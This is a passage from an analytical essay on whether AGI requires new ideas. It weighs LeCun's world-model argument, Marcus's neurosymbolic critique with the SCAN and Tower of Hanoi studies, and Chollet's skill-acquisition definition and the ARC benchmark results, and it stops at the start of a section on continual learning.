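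It also matters how much physical skill AGI requires. An AI that did nearly all the cognitive work people do could still be very bad at folding laundry. For cognitive work, LeCun's general claim about planning matters more than his claim about robots, and his 2022 version of the general claim has not held up. AI agents now pursue written goals for hours, and developers achieved this largely through reinforcement learning and test-time compute, without adding a JEPA.

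LeCun's argument suggests why planning might be easier in software. An agent that isn't sure what a program will do can run it, read the error message and undo the change, so it needs less foresight than a robot carrying a glass or a manager deciding whether to close a factory. Success at programming is therefore good evidence that LLM-based agents can pursue goals, but weaker evidence of how well they predict consequences when mistakes are hard to undo.

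### Whether LLMs already contain world models

An LLM might form a world model without anyone designing it to, because representing how the world works helps it predict text. The best-known evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues with the board game Othello. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it had built a model of the game and was using it.

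Such models can be unreliable in ways that ordinary use doesn't reveal. 蒋 describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, whereas a person with a map in mind would find another street. This is close to the failure LeCun describes, since a planner needs to know what happens when it departs from the usual route. But the researchers trained that model only on directions, so a leading LLM of 2026 may not have the same trouble.

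*From language models to world models*, by CNIL, the French data protection authority, says that larger models that also handle images seem to grasp some of the laws of physics but still reason about them inconsistently. Inconsistent reasoning is a different problem from having no world model, and more training might fix it, as it did many earlier weaknesses. LeCun expects the inconsistency to persist until developers change the models' design.

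LeCun's case is hard to settle because researchers haven't agreed on what a world model should represent, or how anyone would know that it was good enough. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in 蒋's article that "world model" has come to stand for whatever current AI systems lack, and she worries that the industry will use the label for every remaining gap. She expects world models to bring real improvements, but thinks AGI will also need other things, including metacognition, a system's awareness of what it does and doesn't know.

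Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, has a similar worry. He says human world models include layers of cause and effect, hypothetical situations and the thoughts of other people, and he doubts that making today's world models bigger will produce all of these. AGI almost certainly needs a world model in this broad sense, but that claim is of little use to a forecaster. Researchers have already built several world models in a narrower sense, networks that predict the results of actions well enough to guide a robot arm.

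## Systematic reasoning: Marcus and the neurosymbolic critique of deep learning

A person who learns to double a number can double any number, including one nobody has ever written down. Marcus argues that neural networks don't reliably learn rules in this way, and that AI needs explicit symbols as well as networks. His criticism of deep learning is older than LeCun's and has little to do with the physical world.

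The argument goes back to 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might lack it, and know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by saying that the mind builds thoughts out of reusable parts, as a grammar builds sentences out of phrases. A neural network may do the same, but nothing about it guarantees that it will.

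They accepted that a network could run a symbol system, much as a computer chip does. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for anyone who hoped that networks would replace symbols in theories of the mind: networks either fail to explain systematicity or explain it by implementing symbols. The dilemma matters less to a forecaster. If ordinary training produced a network that manipulated symbols internally, engineers would have what they wanted, even though the result might be a problem for a theory of the mind.

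### A network that can copy only even numbers

Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), explains why ordinary training might not produce such a network. Suppose you see these pairs of binary numbers:

1010 → 1010, 0100 → 0100, 1110 → 1110, 0000 → 0000

Marcus trained a small network to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it generally answered 1110, whereas nearly everyone answers 1111.

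The network had one input node and one output node for each digit, with a few nodes in between. Backpropagation changes each connection by

Δw = η × δ × x

Here x is the activity of the node where the connection starts, δ is the error signal at the node where it ends, and η sets the size of the steps. The last input digit was always 0, so x was 0 for its node and the connections from that node never changed. The correct last output digit was also always 0, so the last output node learned to give 0 whatever the input. The other output nodes learned to copy, but the connections to each node changed based only on that node's errors, so the last one learned nothing from the others.

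Marcus stresses that the training procedure has no flaw. The examples fit "copy the number" and "copy three digits, then write 0" equally well. This kind of network learns the second rule, whereas people choose the first.

An operation over a variable would give the human answer. In the rule "output = x", x stands for any number, so an input of 1111 gives 1111, whether or not you have seen 1111 before. Infants seem to learn patterns of this kind. In an experiment by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to phrases such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then looked longer when they heard "wo fe fe" than when they heard "wo fe wo", although all the syllables were new.

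Marcus never said that networks can't represent such rules. If a single node represents the whole number as a quantity, one connection with a strength of 1 will copy any number, odd or even. That network couldn't learn a phone book, though, because no simple formula connects names to numbers. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) also finds that learning to recognise sameness depends on how researchers encode the inputs and train the system. Transformers avoid part of the problem because they use the same parameters at every position in a text, so one that learns to copy a 1 in one place has a good chance of copying it in another.

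### What the symbols add

A neurosymbolic system combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. One example is AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 to solve olympiad geometry problems. A simple geometry problem is to prove that if the sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal.

1. A symbolic engine applies its rules of geometry to the figure and lists everything that follows. Here it gets stuck.
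2. A language model suggests an addition to the figure: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine tries again. AB equals AC, BD equals DC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, so they are congruent.
4. The angles at B and C are therefore equal. If the engine were still stuck, the model would suggest another point or line.

On a set of 30 olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 14 and the full system solved 25, about as many as an average gold medallist.

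AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine makes only valid deductions, and its rules apply to triangles that nobody has drawn before. People can read and check its proofs. The language model guesses which points and lines to add to a figure, because the possibilities are endless. DeepMind also used the engine to produce the language model's training data, by generating random figures and working out what followed from them. This yielded 100 million examples without any human proofs. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) presented the system as a model for what should come after chatbots.

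The drawback is that people have to write the rules. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is known for the "bitter lesson" that methods which improve with more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake", and reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Backpropagation measures the effect of small changes, which usually don't affect whether a rule applies. AlphaGeometry avoids this problem by training its language model separately from its symbolic engine.

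### Learning to "jump twice"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument into a test called SCAN. A network must translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks that were then standard in machine translation.

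After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Then the researchers showed the networks "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination, but "jump" only by itself. The best network got 1.2% of commands such as "jump twice" right. Adding eight longer commands with "jump" to the training data raised this to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The networks needed many examples to generalise, while a person who knows what "twice" means needs none. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation.

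Lake and Baroni suggested either building more structure into the networks or giving them practice at learning new rules. Lake and Baroni (2023) tried the second in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, training a standard transformer on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own invented words and rules. Each puzzle included some commands with their answers, and the network was tested on new combinations. Because a word like "dax" meant something different in each puzzle, memorising its meaning was useless. The network had to learn how to work out meanings from examples and combine them, which researchers call meta-learning.

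People who did one of these puzzles answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, partly because the researchers had included human-like mistakes in its training. For SCAN, the researchers used a simpler method, swapping the meanings of words from one puzzle to the next.

| SCAN test | Best network in 2017 | Transformer with meta-learning in 2023 |
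|---|---|---|
| New mixtures of familiar commands | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| "Jump" seen only by itself | 1.2% | 99.78% |
| Longer action sequences than in training | 20.8% | 0% |

The second row is strong evidence against the view that networks need built-in symbols to be systematic. The same transformer without meta-learning got less than 1% on that test, so the improvement came from the training. Neither the transformer nor meta-learning was new, which makes this a poor candidate for a missing conceptual breakthrough.

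The last row shows the method's limit. The network had practised with new words but not with longer answers. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new puzzle resembles the practice puzzles, and that meta-learning alone won't make a standard network generalise further. A critic can fairly say that they widened the range of the training data without teaching the network to go beyond that range. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) makes a similar criticism of networks trained this way.

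Long sequences are still difficult for networks trained on SCAN itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning works better than imitating correct answers, but accuracy falls as sequences get longer. The system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) is nearly perfect on every version of the test, though it gives a transformer a library of reusable patterns.

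LLMs overcame the problem sooner. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 examples of how to split a command into shorter ones and translate them in turn. The model then got at least 99% of the longer commands right, compared with 16% when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had to supply the strategy, but later reasoning models often break problems down without being told to.

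### Kiwis and the Tower of Hanoi

Two studies from Apple examined whether LLMs that do well on reasoning tests apply rules. For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. A system that had learned the underlying rule should do equally well on every version. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, though GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

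Adding an irrelevant detail reduced accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, which makes 190. The researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five. Such details reduced accuracy by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model they tested.

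That is a real weakness, but it may have more to do with school problems than with how models handle rules, since nearly every number in a school problem is meant to be used. Children make the same mistake. Newer models do this arithmetic easily, but irrelevant remarks can still cause errors. In 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives to a mathematics problem more than doubled the error rate of reasoning models.

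Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) caused a bigger argument. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models handled small stacks well, but their accuracy fell to about zero by ten discs, and giving them the algorithm didn't help. Near that point they also began to reason for less time, although they had plenty of their token budget left.

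Critics made two main objections. The models had to write out every move, and long solutions wouldn't fit within the output limit. Also, some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, because a three-person boat can't get six or more pairs across under the rules, yet the researchers marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls the replies "weak sauce" and points out that the most popular one was an error-ridden joke written by an AI.

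The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. The objection about length is only partly correct. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi with 13 discs would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000, but one with ten discs would need only about 10,000. A later study by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues supports both sides. When the researchers used only solvable river crossings, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages.

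However, a small, steady error rate could look very much like a sudden collapse, even if the model has the rule. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, the chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 73% for five discs, 28% for seven and about one in 30,000 for ten. Marcus could rightly reply that a system that really executes a rule, as a conventional program does, has no such error rate.

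Engineers can work around the errors. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked a small LLM for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move. The researchers supplied the strategy, and ordinary software kept track of the discs. An agent that can run code could more easily write a short program that prints the moves.

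Marcus prefers to build the symbolic part in from the start. He cites a robotics study by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts in which a network combined with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the puzzle 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. On a four-block version that none of the systems had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems never did. The hybrid also used far less energy. Marcus acknowledges that the researchers built the hybrid specifically for this puzzle.

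### Whether an LLM with tools is neurosymbolic

Marcus counts LLMs that run code as neurosymbolic, since a programming language is a system of symbols and rules. His 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* argues that OpenAI and xAI came around to his view without admitting it. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, from April 2026, he says that advance is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code contained a block of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, much of it if-then rules. Marcus attributes Claude Code's success to the symbols rather than to scaling.

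The if-then rules are weak evidence. Almost all software has branches, and by this standard a chatbot with a list of banned words would be neurosymbolic. Critics also say that Marcus used to call LLMs the wrong approach and now claims victory because they can use a computer. This is a little unfair, since he wrote in 2018 that deep learning should be one tool among many. But the critics have a point that if "neurosymbolic" covers every LLM that can run a program, it no longer describes an alternative to what the leading companies were doing anyway.

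It is more useful to distinguish systems by where their rules come from. Engineers built the rules of geometry into AlphaGeometry. When an LLM writes a program for the Tower of Hanoi, it produces the rules itself, and the computer only executes them. The same program works for any number of discs, so the LLM must already have represented the puzzle in general terms. That ability is much closer to what Marcus said networks would struggle to learn.

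Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper even contains an argument for giving the LLM some credit. People often understand complicated sentences better when they have more time or a pencil and paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn take this to show that they knew the rules all along and lacked only memory or attention. An LLM that fails at the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi when it must list the moves, but writes a correct program for any number of discs, seems to be in a similar position.

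### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a demanding test of systematic reasoning because a single invalid step can ruin a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list AI's results in 2026. AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and OpenAI released a proof resolving the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September and hundreds of other results in October. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. De Toffoli and Duede object that such proofs give people no understanding. That may justify mathematicians' disappointment, but it isn't evidence that the AI failed to reason.

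Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step is precise enough for a computer to check. The proof has 17 million lines, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library confirmed that the proof is correct.

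Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doesn't think it brings AGI much closer. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks AI couldn't have done it alone. The proof also relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines that people built over years, and medicine and business have nothing like this. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, an impressive use of brute force that didn't lead to much else.

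The comparison is strained because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude can write software and answer questions about tax. In March, Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for weeks. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Knuth called the model "hybrid", but that is Anthropic's word for a model that can either answer at once or think first, and it doesn't refer to symbolic methods.

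The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a cleaner comparison of systems with and without symbolic tools. In 2024, DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with AlphaGeometry 2, which used a symbolic geometry engine, and AlphaProof, which used the proof checker Lean. A year later, general models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language, without either tool. Developers may have used proof checkers in training, but the models didn't need one to solve the problems. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs can only match patterns unless they are paired with a symbolic engine.

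Lean probably matters more for research proofs, which are much longer. An error rate that does little harm in a two-page proof would ruin one that runs to millions of lines. Lean can reject a bad step as soon as the model writes it, so mistakes don't build up as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. But the model still has to find steps worth trying. Outsiders often can't tell how much a result depends on Lean's feedback. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether its model wrote complete proofs for Lean to check or went back and forth with it. He thought the system could be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data.

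The proofs therefore count against Marcus's old doubt that networks can reason about problems far from their training data, and in favour of his belief that long, exact reasoning benefits from symbolic tools. His remaining argument is about work that no program can check, such as diagnosis or business planning, where an agent's mistakes can pile up unnoticed. If more training makes models reliable at such work, this argument becomes much weaker.

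Marcus regards neurosymbolic AI as only the first of four steps that he set out in 2020. He thinks the field has now taken that step but still needs better ways to handle knowledge, reasoning and world models. By his account, then, combining networks with symbols is no longer a missing idea, and part of what remains is close to what LeCun is trying to build.

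## Learning from few examples: Chollet on skill acquisition and program search

Chollet also wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, but his main complaint is that AI systems usually need far more practice than people do. He thinks most tests don't show this because they measure only a system's final performance.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task by building in the right knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning and could probably learn other things too. A chess program's skill doesn't support that conclusion, since it may come mostly from the programmers' work. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior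 knowledge and experience.

### How the formula works

Imagine the shortest computer program that performs some task well enough. Chollet expresses three quantities as fractions of its length:

- P (priors) is how much of that program the system's starting knowledge already supplies.
- E (experience) is how much relevant new information the system receives in training, added up step by step.
- G (generalisation difficulty) is how much of the program is still missing after you combine the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that handles all the training examples.

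For a single task, the formula is roughly

Intelligence = skill × G / (P + E)

The full version averages this over possible courses of training and a range of tasks, with more weight on the tasks people care about.

Suppose the shortest program for playing a new card game well is 1,000 bits long, and 500 of those bits are missing in the sense above, so G is 0.5. Systems A and B both started with 200 useful bits and now play equally well, so we assign each a skill of 1. A received 300 bits of information in training. B received 1,800 because it learned slowly, and information it failed to absorb counts again each time B receives it.

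- A: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1
- B: 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25

By this measure, A is four times as intelligent as B. If programmers wrote the whole game into a third system, its G would be zero, so it would score zero however well it played.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Chollet claims that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition. For a forecaster, the bigger problem is that inefficient learners can still be useful. An AI that needed a thousand times as much practice as a person could take over that person's job if the practice cost little.

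### One puzzle, and a search for the program behind it

Chollet's practical substitute for the formula was a set of 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that Chollet thinks people are more or less born with, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. They require no language or schooling. Every puzzle has its own rule, to make the test hard to prepare for.

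This one-row puzzle is a simplified version of one in his paper. R is a red square, B is a blue square, and a dot is an empty square.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| R · · · B | · · · R B |
| · R · B · | · · R B · |
| B · · R · | B R · · · |

The new input is · B · · R. Most people would answer · B R · ·, because the red square moves towards the blue one until they touch.

Chollet suggested that a machine could solve such puzzles by program search, which means looking through possible programs for one that explains the examples:

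1. Researchers write a small programming language for grids, with operations such as "find the red object", "move it one square", "repeat until it touches something" and "flip the grid".
2. The computer combines these into programs and runs each program on the three examples.
3. It rejects any program that gets an example wrong. "Flip the grid" fails at once. "Move red to the right until it touches blue" works on the first two examples but fails on the third.
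4. If several programs pass, it chooses one, perhaps the simplest or the one most like programs that solved earlier puzzles.
5. It runs that program on the new input.

Three examples can be enough to find the right program, because the search can reject any program that doesn't reproduce them exactly. The right program would also work on a row of a thousand squares, which is the kind of generalisation Marcus wants.

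Trying every possible program quickly becomes impractical as programs get longer. With 100 operations to choose from at each step, there are 100ⁿ programs that are n steps long. A computer that tests a million programs a second could try every three-step program in one second, but it would need about 12 days for six steps and three million years for ten.

A neural network can help by predicting from the grids which operations are likely to matter. If it narrows the choice to five operations at each step, there are only about ten million ten-step programs, and the search takes ten seconds. But the search will fail if the network leaves out an operation the solution needs. AlphaGeometry divides its work in a similar way.

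Even unguided search did better than many people expected. According to *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), brute-force program search won the first public competition in 2020 by solving 19% of the puzzles, and a combination of such programs could solve nearly half. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle, checked them against the examples, and scored 43%. But each further gain required several times as many programs. Knoop and Chollet estimated that beating the test this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, whereas a person considers only a few possibilities.

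Pattern-matching rules can guide a search in place of a neural network, and such a search can be extremely cheap. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system that works this way. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's test, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won the previous year's competition, it scored 31.53%.

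### What Ndea is trying to build

The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* reports that Chollet left Google after ten years and started a laboratory called Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. Ndea wants to use deep learning to guide program search, so that a system can learn skills from very little data. It compared program search in 2025 to deep learning around 2012, and said that every leading AI company was starting to explore the technique, though most saw it as a small part of what AGI needs. Ndea's long-term goal is an AI that can invent and make discoveries on its own.

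By April 2026, Ndea had widened its ambitions to building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", called Symbolic Descent. The name alludes to gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps. Programs are harder to improve this way because a small change often breaks them. If Ndea finds a good way around that problem, it could well count as a conceptual breakthrough.

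### How the three tests fell

Chollet and Knoop also run ARC Prize, which organises competitions on ARC and tests the leading models. It now uses three versions of ARC. The later scores in this section come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more compute |
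| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | best available model | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

ARC-AGI-1 is the original test. Knoop and Chollet say that one person could solve 98% of its private puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the first AI system to come close to that. Willison (2024) notes that o3's lower compute setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, and that the higher setting used roughly 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet called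 the result a "genuine breakthrough" and denied that brute force explained it.

**ARC-AGI-2** has the same format but harder puzzles. Before its release, Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% and a smart person above 95%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*. The o3 model that OpenAI released scored 3%. In ARC Prize's own trials, the average person solved about 60% of the puzzles, though at least two people solved each one.

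The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% for 20 cents per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next year's winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with a system that ran offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% in twelve hours on four modest chips. Its agents write programs, test them on the examples and revise them, so it is a form of program search in which a language model generates the candidate programs. Frieder credits the result to many small improvements rather than a single decisive one.

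ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a system needs to finish each level on its first attempt, compared with a human baseline (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). This scoring method is closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier tests were, because wasted experience lowers the score.

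People can finish all the games. GPT-6 Astra also finished them all and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It developed its own shorthand for a game's objects and their rules, and used this to plan. The run on the standard setup cost about $26,000, and the run on the adapted setup cost about $19,000.

The two setups differ in memory. On the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. This surrounding software explains only part of the near-perfect score, though Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the score to it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the same kind of memory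 made a large difference to GPT-5.6, but scores on the standard setup also rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. The adapted setup doesn't seem unfair, since a person who plays a new game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago.

Better software can still bring out much more ability than a model shows by itself. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 went from 13% to 95% on the public games with no change to its parameters. Anyone can study those games in advance, so the result is less impressive than the same score on hidden ones, but it suggests that in July the model mainly lacked a good procedure.

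### Seven million parameters

In 2025 ARC Prize gave its first prize for papers to the Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung. The model has about 7 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. It drafts an answer, feeds the draft and its own working back into itself, and revises both, up to 16 times. It was trained only on puzzles, with no text, yet it solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 had scored 3%. CompressARC, which won third prize, solved 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 by training a new network on each puzzle, with no other data.

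Recursion may not be the reason the tiny recursive models did well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde matched them with a small ordinary transformer, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. He trained it on the practice puzzles and the worked examples from the test puzzles. It got a bit more than half of o3's score on the same 400 puzzles, at about a ten-thousandth of the cost. Faisal reports that in 2026 a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2.

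This is good evidence that ideas can replace a huge amount of compute on a narrow task. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, because these networks can only solve the puzzles, and Vakde's can't even read a sentence. A large model's compute also supports many other abilities, and nobody has shown that the tricks behind the small networks would reduce the compute needed for those.

### Scaling, a new idea or a narrower test

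Bigger pretraining runs alone weren't enough for ARC-AGI-1. Four years of them raised the score from 0% to 5%, and then reasoning models raised it to 75.7% within months. GPT-4o's 5% understates what the model could do, since Greenblatt got 43% from it by having it write programs. But his method was also a new way of using the model rather than more pretraining.

So Chollet was right that something was missing, but he and Knoop didn't recognise it when they tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in October 2024. It scored 21% on ARC. They called it the biggest real improvement in generalisation since GPT-2, yet they concluded that it couldn't beat the benchmark and that the missing piece might be as fundamental as deep learning. Two months later, its successor o3 scored 87.5%. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize considered reasoning systems as important as the invention of LLMs.

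In his post on o3, Chollet fits the result into his own theory. He thought o3 was in effect carrying out program search guided by deep learning, where the "programs" are chains of reasoning in ordinary language and the LLM suggests which to try. This is partly right, but it stretches the term, much as Marcus stretches "neurosymbolic". Program search is reliable because a computer can run a candidate program on, say, three examples and check exactly whether it works, and o3 had no such check because a computer can't run a paragraph of reasoning.

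Progress since o3 looks more like scaling. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months without any publicly known change as large as the move to reasoning models. Developers used more reinforcement learning, let models think for longer and improved the software around them. This matches Frieder's experience of many useful changes but no decisive one. An unpublished idea may still have played a part. Marcus (2026) complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that outsiders know little about how that model works.

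The tests also measured something narrower than general intelligence. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 was solving open problems in mathematics while scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a contrast that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous. Evidently a model can score low without being weak in general, and the small networks scored fairly high without being strong. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites research showing that people and AI find different puzzles hard, so a score may not mean the same thing for both. Chollet had warned of this in 2019, when he called his claims for ARC highly speculative and compared them to the hope in the 1970s that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities.

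Practice can also inflate scores. ARC was meant to be a test nobody could cram for, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of new forms of contamination, in which models benefit from having seen similar material in training. By the 2019 paper's reasoning, some of their skill may come from that training rather than from an ability to learn efficiently. The paper also advises against using such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than people are born with, which rules out every LLM. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a game but not the enormous amount of text and practice that came before. Astra has shown that it can learn an unfamiliar game about as quickly as a person, and Chollet's critics can fairly cite that as a real achievement. But it hasn't shown that it could do this with anything like a person's prior experience.

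Chollet still thinks AGI needs new ideas. When o3 came out, he said it wasn't AGI, and that AGI would have arrived once nobody could think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI (SiliconANGLE, 2024). ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to Faisal, its organisers accept that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally, but they think it still falls short at invention. They plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. If most people can't do those tasks either, the new test won't measure the gap Chollet described in 2024.

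Chollet can reasonably say that he designed each test to find whatever gap remained, so replacing a beaten test isn't unfairly changing the standard. But the gaps have been closing faster. AI took about five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, at most 15 months on ARC-AGI-2 and, with the adapted setup, less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

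## Continual learning: the gap most often named inside the laboratories

What GPT-6 Astra learns about a new game doesn't stay in the model, so it has to work out the rules again next time unless someone gives it its old notes. A model capable of continual learning would retain what it learns from experience after deployment, without losing earlier abilities. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, continual learning often tops the list when people ask researchers what is missing on the path to AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also lists it as missing.

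Developers already have several ways to give a model new information:

| Method | Where the information goes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long context window | The text the model is working on | It disappears when the session ends |
| Stored notes | Files the model writes for itself | The model must know what to write down, and understand it later |
| Retrieval | A searchable collection of documents | The model has to find the right document and fit it into its context |
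| Periodic retraining | The parameters | Updates are infrequent, and developers choose what goes into them |

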